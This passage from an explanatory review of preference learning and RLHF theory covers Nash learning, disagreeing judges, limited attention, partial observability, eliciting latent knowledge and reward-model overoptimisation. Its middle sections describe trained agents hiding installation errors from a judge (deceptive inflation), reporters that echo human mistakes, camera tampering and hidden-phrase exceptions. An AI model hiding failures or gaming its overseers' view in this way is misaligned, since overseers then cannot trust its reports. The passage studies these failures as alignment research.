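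Here P is the chance that a person prefers an output drawn from π to one drawn from π′. This is a two-player game whose solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can do better by switching policy. An equilibrium always exists, and its policy wins at least half the time against any other. For the three movements, the equilibrium policy chooses each a third of the time. A policy that always chose A would lose two-thirds of its comparisons with one that always chose C. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) notes that this solution is also known as a maximal lottery and is Condorcet consistent, which means that if one option beats every other head to head, the policy always chooses it.

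In practice, the policy being trained generates one output and an alternative policy generates another. In one version, the alternative is a blend of the current and starting policies. The preference model estimates the chance that a person would prefer the first output, and reinforcement learning uses this estimate as the reward, with a KL penalty as before. Munos and colleagues tested the method on summarisation with a language model as the simulated judge.

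The argument for the method includes an example with three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle among three outputs. If the first type makes up 30 per cent of people and the others 35 per cent each, the equilibrium policy produces the outputs 35, 35 and 30 per cent of the time. A policy that maximises the Bradley-Terry score always produces the first output. If the first type grows to slightly more than a third, the score-maximising policy switches entirely to the second output, while the equilibrium policy barely changes.

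The example makes reward models look worse than they are in practice, because it omits the KL penalty from the reward-based policy. The three scores are almost equal, so at a moderate λ that policy would also stay close to its starting probabilities and would not change abruptly when the population changed slightly.

The two methods can disagree even when a Bradley-Terry score fits perfectly. Suppose one policy's answers always score 1, while another's score 0 four times in five and 10 otherwise. The second policy has the higher average score, 2 against 1, but people would prefer the first policy's answer about 58 per cent of the time. A developer should favour the second policy if they care how strongly people prefer an answer, and the first if they care only how often people prefer it.

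Most work on Nash learning concerns short interactions. Colaço Carr and colleagues extended it to decision problems of unlimited length and proved that, under standard conditions, finding an exact solution takes time polynomial in the number of states and actions, as it does with ordinary rewards. But the preference model still learns from the judges' verdicts, so if people's choices form a cycle because they overlooked different things in different pairs, the equilibrium preserves the effects of those oversights.

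### Judges who disagree

Developers usually pool verdicts from many people, often ignoring who gave which. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider a pair of outputs, A and B, on which such anonymous verdicts split evenly. Every judge might waver and pick at random. Half the judges might always want A and the other half B. Or every judge might consider the outputs tied and choose only because they have to. These three populations produce identical data, however many verdicts the developer collects.

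The developer's best response depends on why the judges disagree. Averaging the verdicts makes sense if the disagreement is noise, but a lasting split may call for different policies for different users. If the judges didn't want to choose, it may be better to ask them for more information.

Collecting the verdicts differently can distinguish the three populations. If each person judges the same pair twice, the two verdicts always match in the population with a lasting split, but match only half the time in the other two. Adding a button for declining to choose, like those in Christiano and colleagues' interface, then distinguishes judges who waver from judges who see a tie.

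Saravanan and colleagues tested these ideas only on synthetic data that fit their assumptions. With 512 anonymous verdicts per pair and up to 64 of each richer kind, a rule that used all three kinds of data reliably chose the right response. The rule that used only anonymous verdicts did little better than chance. Reward-model datasets rarely have close to 512 verdicts on one pair, so a developer would have to pool data across similar pairs, which requires further assumptions.

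Anonymous comparisons also hide which preferences belong to the same person. Suppose half of one population ranks three answers A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. In a second population, half rank them B, A, C and the other half C, A, B. Every pair splits evenly in both populations, but the compromise answer is B in the first and A in the second. Asking each person to rank all three answers would reveal the difference. According to Raheja and Pochhi, recovering the mixture of judge types requires rankings of at least three outputs. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) attributes a similar result to Chidambaram and others, who analysed DPO and found that pairwise verdicts can be insufficient when groups differ systematically.

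Disagreement matters even to a developer who only wants to maximise the average person's reward. Suppose three-quarters of judges prefer A by 5 points and a quarter prefer B by 20. About 74.5 per cent of the verdicts go to A, just as they would if everyone preferred A by 1.07 points. Yet the average gap is −1.25, in favour of B. The logistic function flattens out for large gaps, so a judge who would hate an answer counts for little more than one who would mildly dislike it. (This average also assumes that one person's points are worth the same as another's, which no comparison can establish.)

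*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that the usual estimation methods cannot recover how much judges' reward gaps vary if the verdicts are anonymous. It also shows that developers can estimate this variation from pairs of verdicts known to come from the same person, without a full profile of each judge.

### Comparing regret instead of reward

Skalse and colleagues assume that the judge adds up the reward in each trajectory or clip. W. Bradley Knox and others propose that people instead compare regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best possible from the same starting point.

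Suppose a car loses one point for every minute before it reaches its destination. In one clip, it starts far away and drives for three minutes along the shortest route. In another, it starts nearby and drives for three minutes in the wrong direction. The total reward in each clip is −3, so a judge who compares total reward would have no preference. A judge who compares regret prefers the first clip, because the second car's detour adds six minutes to its trip, three driving away and three driving back.

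A reward model that assumes summed reward would fit this verdict by scoring correct turns higher than wrong ones. On the same roads this does little harm, since a policy that maximises the score still takes the correct turns. But the scores now contain information about the road layout. If a new bridge made a previously wrong turn part of the fastest route, a policy that followed the old scores would avoid that turn, whereas a penalty of one point per minute would still be correct.

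The two theories give the same result when a judge compares complete answers to the same prompt. Each answer's regret is the best possible score for that prompt minus the answer's own score, so the best possible score cancels in the comparison. The difference between the theories matters more for short clips of a longer task, such as those in Christiano and colleagues' robot experiments. They told judges to consider only events in the clip, which is closer to judging by summed reward, but the judges may still have credited a robot for actions that seemed likely to lead to success later.

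### Attention and defaults

A judge who can see everything in an output may still not notice what matters. In July 2026, Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, proposed a simple model of such verdicts:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × value gap

The value gap is how much better the judge would find output A than output B after taking in all the relevant information. Attention is a multiplier that shrinks towards zero when the difference is hard to notice. The default is a pull towards one output for some other reason, such as its position on the screen or a familiar format.

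Suppose judges prefer A 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to log-odds of 1. Each row of this table fits that result exactly:

| Value gap in favour of A | Attention | Default towards A | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1 | 0 | 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 2 | 2 + 1 × (−1) = 1 |
| +10 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 + 0.1 × 10 = 1 |

In the second row, B is the better answer, but most judges choose A, perhaps because A sounds more confident. A Bradley-Terry model would score A higher in all three cases.

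Xing proves that this ambiguity is general, since some set of defaults can make any verdict probabilities fit any proposed values for the outputs. More verdicts, a larger reward model or a different estimator cannot remove the ambiguity without some further restriction. If defaults are zero, the majority's choice in each pair cannot be the worse output, so the verdicts do limit the possible values. But attention can still vary between pairs, so the sizes of the gaps in value remain unknown.

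The restrictions needed to infer a judge's values are partly a matter of values themselves. For example, a list of choices cannot show whether a preference for short answers is a bias to remove or something the judge wants, so someone has to decide. A bias towards whichever answer appears on the left is easier to handle, because showing each pair in both orders cancels it on average. Swapping the order does not remove a bias towards confident language, because the language stays with the answer wherever it appears.

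An even split is ambiguous in the same way. The two answers may be equally good, or one may contain a serious error that almost nobody notices. Low attention also makes each verdict less informative. Suppose there is no default, the value gap is either +1 or −1, and the developer wants to identify which it is with at most a 5 per cent chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, the developer needs at least 4 verdicts if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1, even if the developer knows the level of attention.

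Xing proposes separating close pairs from hard ones by recording how judges reach their verdicts, especially how long they take, and by using assistance that directs their attention to the relevant differences. The evidence comes from an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true gap in every trial. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the gap (0.0001 bits), while the response time carried 0.035 bits. The experiment also tracked participants' eyes. People tended to choose the bar they had looked at for longer, as a default would predict, although their gaze may have followed a choice they were already making.

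This is some evidence that response times help, and it is consistent with Kaufmann and colleagues' use of them to estimate the strength of a preference. But judging angles is much simpler than judging an essay or a piece of code. A person who instantly picks the more confident answer also responds quickly, so a strong default could look like a large value gap. Response times are useful as extra evidence, but they do not solve the identification problem by themselves.

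### Fitting scores that do not exist

Developers fit Bradley-Terry models whether or not the assumptions hold. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what they get with unlimited data. For each pair, there is a true probability that the data favour the first output, and the model predicts some other probability. The fitted scores minimise

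the average over pairs of KL(true probability, predicted probability)

where each pair's weight is how often it appears in the data. If some set of scores can match every true probability, the fit finds it. Otherwise the result is a compromise that depends on which pairs the developer chose to compare.

In an example from Xing, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Judges prefer A to B 60 per cent of the time, A to C 60 per cent and B to C 88 per cent, because the difference between B and C is the easiest to notice. The majority is right about every pair, but no set of scores matches these figures. The log-odds for A over B (0.4) and for B over C (2) would have to add up to the log-odds for A over C, which are only 0.4.

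If the three pairs appear equally often, the best-fitting scores are 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. The reward model ranks B above A even though A is better and wins both of its comparisons. If A and B appear together twice as often as each of the other pairs, the scores become 1.09 for A and 1.00 for B, and the ranking is correct, although the judges and their preferences are the same. A preference model like those used in Nash learning avoids this error because it can learn each pair's probability separately.

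The Bradley-Terry model can fit a set of preferences well even when its scores don't reflect anyone's values. Pukdee and colleagues show that the model holds automatically if, for each prompt, the preferred and rejected outputs come from two independent sources. For example, a developer might label every answer from a strong model as the winner and every answer from a weak model as the loser. The fitted score for an answer is then the logarithm of the ratio of the strong model's probability of writing it to the weak model's, so the score describes the two models even though no person judged the answers.

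Theorems like these identify errors that more data of the same kind cannot correct, provided their assumptions hold. They don't show how large the errors are in practice. For instance, Xing's proof allows defaults of any size but does not show that real judges have large ones.

Xing measured how far real verdicts depart from what scores can represent, using 15,001 votes comparing 32 language models on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. The part of the voting pattern that no set of scores could represent was 4.2 per cent of the total, compared with about 2.5 per cent expected from chance alone. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), though it weakened when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side. The excess may come from pooling different people and prompts rather than from limited attention. The loss from using scores was small,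 at 0.0034 bits per vote.

That figure covers only errors that make the verdicts inconsistent with one another. If every judge gives the same bonus to a confident tone, the bonus becomes part of each answer's score. The Bradley-Terry model can then fit the verdicts perfectly while ranking a confident wrong answer above a hesitant correct one.

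## Theory: what is rewarded when the judge sees only part

Skalse and colleagues proved that unlimited comparisons determine the best policy if the judge sees everything the policy does. Lang and colleagues kept the other main assumptions, including the Bradley-Terry model and a single judge with fixed values, but let the judge see only part of what the policy does. Training can then favour a worse policy because it looks better to the judge, even if the data is unlimited and the judge knows that the view is partial.

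### A judge who guesses what happened

In this model, the policy sees the full state of the world, while the judge sees only an observation of it, such as a log file. Different runs of the policy can produce the same observations. The judge therefore forms a belief about which run took place, and values the observations at the average return under that belief:

V(o) = the sum over runs s of B(s given o) × G(s)

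Here G(s) is the return (total true reward) of run s, and B(s given o) is the probability the judge assigns to s after seeing o. The judge prefers observations o₁ to o₂ with probability σ(V(o₁) − V(o₂)).

Standard RLHF treats the verdicts as if the judge had seen the runs themselves. As with full observation, unlimited verdicts fix the difference between any two learned returns, written Ĝ. That difference now reflects how the runs look to the judge:

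Ĝ(s₁) − Ĝ(s₂) = V(O(s₁)) − V(O(s₂))

O(s) is what the judge sees of run s, and V(O(s)) is how valuable the run looks to the judge. The learned return of a run equals V(O(s)) up to a constant. A policy's apparent return is the average of V(O(s)) over its runs, and its true return is the average of G(s). Training raises the apparent return, which can differ from the true return. Lang and colleagues show that DPO has the same problem.

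The derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning a given state always looks the same to the judge. If the view varied at random, the share of verdicts for a run would be an average of several values of σ, and inverting σ would no longer recover the average of V.

This can happen even when the judge reasons well, because a real judge has to rely on expectations about how the policy behaves, and training then changes that behaviour. Apparent and true returns would be equal for a perfect reasoner who knew exactly which policy was running and how its environment worked, but that person could calculate the policy's average return without watching anything.

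A judge cannot always compensate for a partial view by giving different verdicts. In an example adapted from Lang and colleagues, a policy can aim for outcome A, worth 0, outcome B, worth 1, or outcome C, worth 10. Aiming for C produces A one time in ten. The judge cannot tell B from C, so standard RLHF gives them the same score whatever the verdicts. If that score is higher than A's, the best policy under the scores aims for B, because aiming for B always produces B. If it is lower, the policy aims for A. Neither set of scores leads the policy to aim for C, although doing so is worth 9 on average.

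Lang and colleagues regard their assumptions about the judge as optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad in practice, but only tests on people can show whether they are right.

### Two ways to look better than the best policy

A run can look better or worse than it is, so there are two kinds of error:

overestimation error = max(0, V(O(s)) − G(s))

underestimation error = max(0, G(s) − V(O(s)))

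A policy's overestimation and underestimation errors are averages over its runs. Lang and colleagues compare the trained policy with one that is optimal for the true reward. The trained policy shows deceptive inflation if its overestimation error and apparent return are both higher than the optimal policy's. It shows overjustification if its underestimation error and true return are both lower, meaning that the judge underestimates it less but it performs worse.

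Emmons gave Filan an example of overjustification. A child who has to clean the house carries the broom through the living room on every trip, so the parents can see that the cleaning is under way. The detour slows the cleaning and interrupts the parents while they watch television.

The main theorem assumes deterministic observations. It states that a policy that maximises apparent return but not true return must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to any policy that maximises true return but not apparent return. The proof starts from the two errors. At most one of them is above zero for any run, so the first minus the second always equals V(O(s)) − G(s). Averaging over runs gives

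overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent return − true return

The trained policy has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the truly optimal policy, so the gap between apparent and true return is larger. That gap equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must have risen, underestimation must have fallen, or both. Higher overestimation with a higher apparent return is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation with a lower true return is overjustification.

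The theorem holds very widely because it rests on this simple accounting, but it does not quantify the loss. It also allows a trained policy to look worse than it is. Suppose a judge cannot tell an action worth 10 from one worth −100, or an action worth 8 from one worth 6, and considers the two actions in each pair equally likely. Actions in the first pair then look worth −45, and those in the second look worth 7. Training may settle on the action worth 8, although an action worth 10 was available. This counts as overjustification because the judge underrates the chosen action by only 1 point but would have underrated the better one by 55.

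Neither definition refers to the policy's internals. Emmons told Filan that the researchers deliberately left out any claim that the system reasons about the judge, because trial and error can produce the same behaviour. If opening a refrigerator door happened to convince someone that a robot had cleaned the whole house, training would reinforce opening the door.

The choice of reference policy also matters. A robot that stands still leaves its owner ignorant of the names on page 79 of the phone book, but few people would call that deception. Lang and colleagues avoid such cases by counting only errors about the return and by comparing the policy with one that does the task well. Filan raised the concern that the truly optimal policy might tell the judge many things that are hard to convey, so a policy that fell short of it could count as deceptive. He also suggested that overjustification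 may help someone who is designing the next system and wants to know how the current one is doing. That benefit counts under the definition only if it is part of the true reward.

### When hiding an error pays

Lang and colleagues consider an agent that installs software by typing commands and a judge who reads only the log. The agent first installs graphics drivers, which earns 1 point. It can then stop or try to install CUDA, a toolkit for running computations on graphics chips. Success earns another 10 points and failure loses 5. The agent can also add an instruction that discards error messages, which makes the log of a failed installation identical to the log of an agent that stopped after the drivers. The judge would deduct a further d points for a hidden error.

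Let h be the probability that the judge, on seeing this short log, assigns to a hidden failure.

| After the drivers, the agent | True return | Value to the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | 1 − h(5 + d) |
| Fails to install CUDA and logs the error | −4 | −4 |
| Fails to install CUDA and hides the error | −4 − d | 1 − h(5 + d) |
| Installs CUDA, with or without the instruction | 11 | 11 |

Discarding error messages makes a difference only when the installation fails. It pays if 1 − h(5 + d) is greater than −4, which means

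h < 5 / (5 + d)

If d is 1, the system benefits from hiding a failure unless the judge is at least 83 per cent sure that a short log conceals one. If d is 15, the threshold falls to 25 per cent, because a judge who strongly dislikes hidden errors marks down a suspicious log more heavily.

Suppose the installation works half the time, h is 50 per cent and d is 1.

| Policy | True return | Apparent return |
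|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training favours the policy that hides errors, although the judge would prefer the one that logs them. This is deceptive inflation, because the judge overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 points on average and makes no error about the logging policy.

A more suspicious judge would fix the problem here, but not when CUDA is unlikely to install. If the chance of success is below one in three, the agent should stop after installing the drivers. However suspicious the judge is, standard RLHF never teaches the agent to stop as long as success is possible, because a hidden attempt produces either the same log as stopping or a visible success, and so looks better on average.

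When the judge's suspicion is below the threshold, the agent learns to make hidden attempts. Above the threshold, it makes logged attempts, because a visible failure looks better to the judge than a log that shows nothing. If the chance of success is 10 per cent, h is 90 per cent and d is 1, a logged attempt has a true return of −2.5. Stopping has a true return of 1, but the judge estimates it at −4.4. The agent therefore engages in overjustification by making an attempt that will probably fail, to avoid appearing to have hidden a failure.

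### When too much suspicion makes extra logging pay

In a second example, the agent has installed Python and can add NumPy, a numerical library. The default log records only failures, so a quiet success looks the same as not trying. The agent can instead request verbose output, which proves that the installation worked, but the judge would rather not read it. Compared with stopping, a quiet success is worth 5 points, a verbose success 4 and a failure −1. The installation works half the time. The judge's trust is the probability they assign to a quiet success when the log shows only Python.

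| Policy | True return | Apparent return at 10% trust | Apparent return at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install NumPy quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy with verbose output | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Training produces an agent with verbose output when the judge's trust is below 30 per cent, and one that never tries to install NumPy when trust is above that level. No level of trust produces the quiet installation that the judge wants, because skipping the installation gives the same short log with no risk of a visible failure.

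At 90 per cent trust, the policy that stops meets both definitions. The judge overestimates it by 4.5 points. Its underestimation error is lower than the optimal policy's, because it produces no quiet successes to underrate. A policy can therefore meet the definition of overjustification without giving the judge any extra information.

Lang and colleagues checked these predictions by training policies on verdicts from a simulated judge, varying the penalty and the judge's beliefs. The learned behaviour matched the formula in every CUDA setting and in all but four of the NumPy settings.

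### What stays unknown when the judge's beliefs are known

Part of the trouble is that standard RLHF models the judge incorrectly. A developer who knew the judge's beliefs could look for returns whose averages under those beliefs explain the verdicts. Lang and colleagues prove that two sets of returns lead to the same verdicts exactly when they differ by a constant plus a change that averages to zero under the judge's belief for every observation. It must also be possible to produce the change by altering the rewards of individual states, which rules out many candidates. They call the set of changes that meet both conditions the ambiguity. If it contains only the zero change, unlimited verdicts determine the returns up to a constant, as they do with full observation.

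In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log with or without the instruction to discard errors, so the judge's verdicts determine only the average reward for the two outcomes. If the judge thinks them equally likely, a reward of 10 for each would fit the verdicts, but so would 5 for success with normal logging and 15 for success with errors discarded. If the developer's algorithm settled on 5 and 15, it would train an agent that hides errors, even if the developer had a perfect model of the judge's beliefs.

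The NumPy example has no ambiguity. Runs that skip Python show how much worse a logged failure is than doing nothing. The value of stopping after Python is that difference plus the score of a run in which NumPy fails after Python. If the short log scores 0.5 points more than that value, and the judge thinks quiet success has a 10 per cent chance, quiet success must be worth 5 points more than stopping.

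Lang and colleagues trained policies both ways in four cases, with a penalty of 1 for hidden errors or verbose output.

| Task and chance of success | Judge's belief on seeing a short log | Best policy | Standard RLHF | Beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% | 50% hidden failure | Try, log errors | Try, hide errors | Try, hide errors |
| CUDA, 10% | 90% hidden failure | Stop | Try, log errors | Stop |
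| NumPy, 50% | 90% quiet success | Install quietly | Stop | Install quietly |
| NumPy, 50% | 10% quiet success | Install quietly | Install with verbose output | Install quietly |

Modelling the judge's beliefs gave the best policy in three of the four cases. It failed in the first CUDA case, which Lang and colleagues attribute to the ambiguity between the two kinds of success. The other CUDA case has the same ambiguity, and they attribute the correct result there to luck. The method therefore had a theoretical guarantee only in the two NumPy cases. All four environments have just a few states, and the simulated judge supplied exact choice probabilities.

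A developer would know a real person's beliefs only approximately. When there is no ambiguity, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred returns, but how small the errors in the beliefs must be depends on the case. In the NumPy example, a developer who assumed 20 per cent trust when the true figure was 10 would value quiet success at 2.5 points instead of 5. If the developer assumed 80 per cent when the true figure was 90, the value would be 5.6 instead of 5.

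People also do not assign probabilities to every possible history of a computer system. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, replace these probabilities with beliefs about a smaller set of features, such as whether the simulated robot hand grasped the ball. The judge scores a clip by adding up the value of the features they believe are present. If a developer knew that the judge mistook hovering for grasping, they could attribute the judge's approval to grasping rather than hovering. The framework also covers judges who see everything but lack expertise, since they may be wrong about a feature such as whether a mathematical proof is correct.

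The ambiguity disappears if the judge's beliefs vary enough across observations to cover all the combinations of features that can occur. A judge who never suspects that the hand is hovering gives no evidence about how bad they think hovering is. Lang and Forré accept that nobody can write down a person's features exactly. They prove that a broader model can replace the true one if it can represent every return function and pattern of feedback that the true model allows and has no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building such a model by adapting a foundation model (a large model trained for general use), but leave the experiments to later work.

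Developers can also improve what the judge sees. *RLHS* (2025) proposes collecting verdicts in hindsight, because people are less uncertain about outcomes they have experienced than about future ones. A user who praised a clean installation log might change their verdict after trying to run a program that needs CUDA. Lang and colleagues also mention combining a few expensive judgements based on full observations with many cheap ones based on partial observations.

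### Policies that agree on every judged output

Even a judge who saw every action and every state of the world would not see the policy's internals. Two policies that give the same outputs with the same probabilities on every judged input therefore have the same chance of earning any given set of verdicts. Bayes' rule then gives

odds after the verdicts = odds before the verdicts × (probability of the verdicts under policy 1 ÷ probability under policy 2)

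The fraction in brackets is 1, so if a developer initially thought training was nine times as likely to produce policy 1 as policy 2, a million verdicts would leave the odds at nine to one.

This matters mainly if the policies would behave differently on inputs that nobody judged. If they give identical outputs on all possible inputs, their internal differences never affect anyone (although further training might change the policies differently). Judging more inputs therefore helps, but judges can't cover them all. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible prompts of 100 tokens.

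Random sampling can still put an upper bound on how often a policy fails. If a judge checks 3,000 inputs drawn at random from ordinary use and finds no failures, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. This holds only if future inputs resemble the sample and the judge would recognise every failure. The check also cannot rule out rare failures, and a rate just under 0.1 per cent could mean almost a million failures in a billion uses.

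Access to internals could provide evidence about how a policy behaves on unjudged inputs. For example, if a policy's activations included a test for a phrase that changes its behaviour, a developer might find the test without guessing the phrase. Later audits of models with deliberately planted objectives test whether current methods can do this.

Which of the two policies training produces can depend on the initial network and on regularisation, which developers often add to penalise properties such as large parameters. A policy that makes an exception for one unjudged phrase must recognise that phrase, so a process that favours simpler solutions may not produce it unless something in training rewards the exception.

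This reply is strong because judges see only a tiny share of possible inputs, and RLHF could not work on new prompts unless training tended to extend judged behaviour sensibly. The argument from identical verdicts does not show that a policy will behave arbitrarily where nobody has checked.

However, these tendencies come from the network and the training method, and the developer cannot confirm from the verdicts that the tendencies favour the intended policy. The usual KL penalty does not help, since it is the same for both policies when judges cover the training prompts. A preference for simple solutions could also favour the wrong policy. "Do what is good" and "do what the judge will think is good" lead to the same outputs wherever the judge is right, and it is not obvious which is simpler for a network to learn. Any mistaken verdicts favour the policy of doing what the judge will think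 is good.

### Asking the system what the judge cannot see

A system that knows what the judge missed might be able to report it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explores this idea through an imaginary vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People rate the predicted videos, and a search procedure picks actions whose videos should earn high ratings. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video accurately, the predictor probably has to represent the tampering somewhere in its activations, even though the video doesn't show it.

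The baseline proposal adds a second output, called the reporter, to the predictor. The reporter reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. People train it on easy cases, where they are confident of the answer, and hope it also answers honestly in hard cases.

At least two kinds of reporter would do well in this training. A direct translator finds the predictor's representation of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A human simulator predicts what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and reports that. On the easy cases both reporters are right and have the same loss. When the camera shows a convincing fake, the translator reports the theft, but the simulator says the diamond is safe. If people mislabel some of the training cases, the simulator gets a lower loss than the translator because it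 reproduces their mistakes. The reporter can therefore learn the errors in people's labels, as a reward model can, even though it can read activations.

The three researchers developed the problem at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI system's model of the world and a human's. A person thinks about diamonds and robbers, but the predictor may use quantities that match no human concept, in which case nobody can label the correct translation by inspection.

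Christiano, Cotra and Xu first tried to collect better labels. A person who planned the tampering could label the result, since they would know things an observer missed. But a reporter could still score perfectly by simulating a more thorough observer, and then fail on tampering that relied on physics no human understood. AI assistants could teach people more of that physics, but the predictor might still learn facts in training that people and their assistants could not discover with a similar amount of computation.

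They then turned to regularisation, looking for penalties that would favour the translator even when both reporters gave the same answers in training.

| What training penalises | Why this might favour the translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | It needs a dictionary between two models, while the simulator needs a full model of human reasoning | If the predictor is large enough, the dictionary may be the more complex of the two |
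| Computing time | It can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached | Simulating a person may be cheap on the training questions |
| Reliance on late steps in the prediction | The predictor works out the theft before it works out the final video | What a person will believe may become clear before what is true |
| Working with many different predictors | It depends on the details of one predictor, while the simulator needs only the video and actions | A simulator could check for the expected predictor and give nonsense answers with any other |
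| Inconsistent answers across similar cases | The simulator reports tampering only where a person would notice it | A dishonest reporter could learn to give consistent answers |

They judged none of these penalties sufficient, but they considered penalties on computing time promising enough to leave open for further research. They rejected a method if they could describe any plausible case in which it failed, however unlikely, because they wanted one that would still work for systems far more capable than people. The counterexamples therefore show that no penalty in the table guarantees an honest reporter, but not how often each would produce one in practice.

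In 2022 ARC published *ELK prize results*, a review of proposals from a public competition. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary with the predictor's internal state, since a simulator gives the same answer whenever the video and actions look the same. ARC's counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick any story that fits the video. Its answers vary as required but carry no information about the diamond.

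EleutherAI, which also works on the problem, says on its *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* project page that there is no surefire way to understand what trained models believe.

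## Experiments with simulated judges

Measuring how training affects the true reward is expensive when the judge is a person, because every new version of the policy needs thousands of new verdicts. A program or a large model can score millions of outputs cheaply, so researchers who use one as the judge can compare the true reward with the proxy reward throughout training.

The source of the true reward determines what an experiment with a simulated judge can measure. In some experiments, the true reward is the judge's own score. The judge is then right by definition, so the experiment measures only how far the reward model departs from the judge. In others, the true reward depends on a fact hidden from the judge, such as whether a flight booking went through. These experiments can also measure the effect of the judge's mistakes, but applying the results to people requires assuming that they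 make mistakes like those of the program or language model acting as the judge.

### Overoptimisation curves

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the usual starting point. Gao and colleagues treated the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the true reward. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring one as better. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

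The proxy reward kept rising, but the true reward rose, peaked and then fell. Researchers call the falling part overoptimisation. Gao and colleagues found that two short formulas fit the curves. Both use a distance d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the initial one:

best-of-N: gain in true reward = d × (α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gain in true reward = d × (α − β log d)

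The gain is measured in standard deviations of the gold score. α sets how much each unit of distance helps at first, and β sets how quickly the benefit reverses. (This β is unrelated to the β that many papers use for the KL penalty.) Both coefficients are fitted to the data and differ between the two methods.

Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-N. The gain then peaks at 1 standard deviation above the starting policy, when d = α/(2β) = 2. This is a KL divergence of 4, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers. Choosing from 60,000 answers raises d to 3.2 and reduces the gain to 0.66 standard deviations. With reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at d = exp(α/β − 1) and declines more gently because log d grows slowly. If the formulas held that far, the gain would disappear at 4 times the peak's KL divergence under best-of-N and at 7.4 times under reinforcement learning.

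Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the curve up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula is less reliable because it implies an infinitely steep gain at the start, which cannot be right.

Two kinds of error help to explain the shape. One is random noise in the proxy. If the noise varies as much as the true reward does, about half of any gain in the proxy is real, and the other half comes from selecting outputs that scored too high by chance. Under simple assumptions, such noise slows the improvement in true reward but never reverses it. The other kind arises when training produces outputs unlike those the reward model learned from. If longer answers were always better in the comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping. Gao and colleagues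 expect the second kind to account for most of the decline.

Larger reward models did better. Under reinforcement learning, α stayed roughly constant across reward model sizes while β fell smoothly, so a policy could be optimised further against a larger reward model before the true reward dropped. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four times as much data gave a large benefit that going over the same data four times did not.

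Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not exploit the proxy faster. Its true reward started higher and rose less, but peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend. Gao and colleagues also warn that their models were not capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

Changing the strength of the KL penalty, and so λ, did not measurably change a policy's true reward at a given distance from its starting point. A stronger penalty only made training settle earlier, much like stopping the run early. Gao and colleagues caution that this result may depend on their training settings, and they ran their other reinforcement learning experiments with no penalty.

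KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. PPO moved much further than best-of-N for the same improvement, partly because a policy can change in ways unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy reward, and PPO reached a slightly higher peak.

None of these curves include errors by the judge. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this and give the robot hand as an example of what their setup leaves out. A reward model that perfectly copied the judges of the robot hand would show no overoptimisation by this measure.

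### What more comparisons buy

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how the curves depend on the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model the gain in true reward can be at most

s × √(2 × the smaller of K and log(1 + 2pM))

where s is the standard deviation of the true reward across outputs, K is the KL divergence the policy may use, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of outputs that are relevant to a given prompt.

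Both limits come from how far the best of many random draws exceeds the average. The best of N draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average, and choosing it produces a KL divergence of about log N. The gain therefore grows with the square root of the KL divergence, as Gao and colleagues had found for the early part of their curves. The number of comparisons also limits the gain, because M comparisons involve at most 2M different outputs. A developer who knows nothing about any other output can't do better than pick the best of those 2M.

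To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest true reward that best-of-N could reach. With the smallest proxy and noiseless verdicts, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57.1 per cent for a straight line in M.

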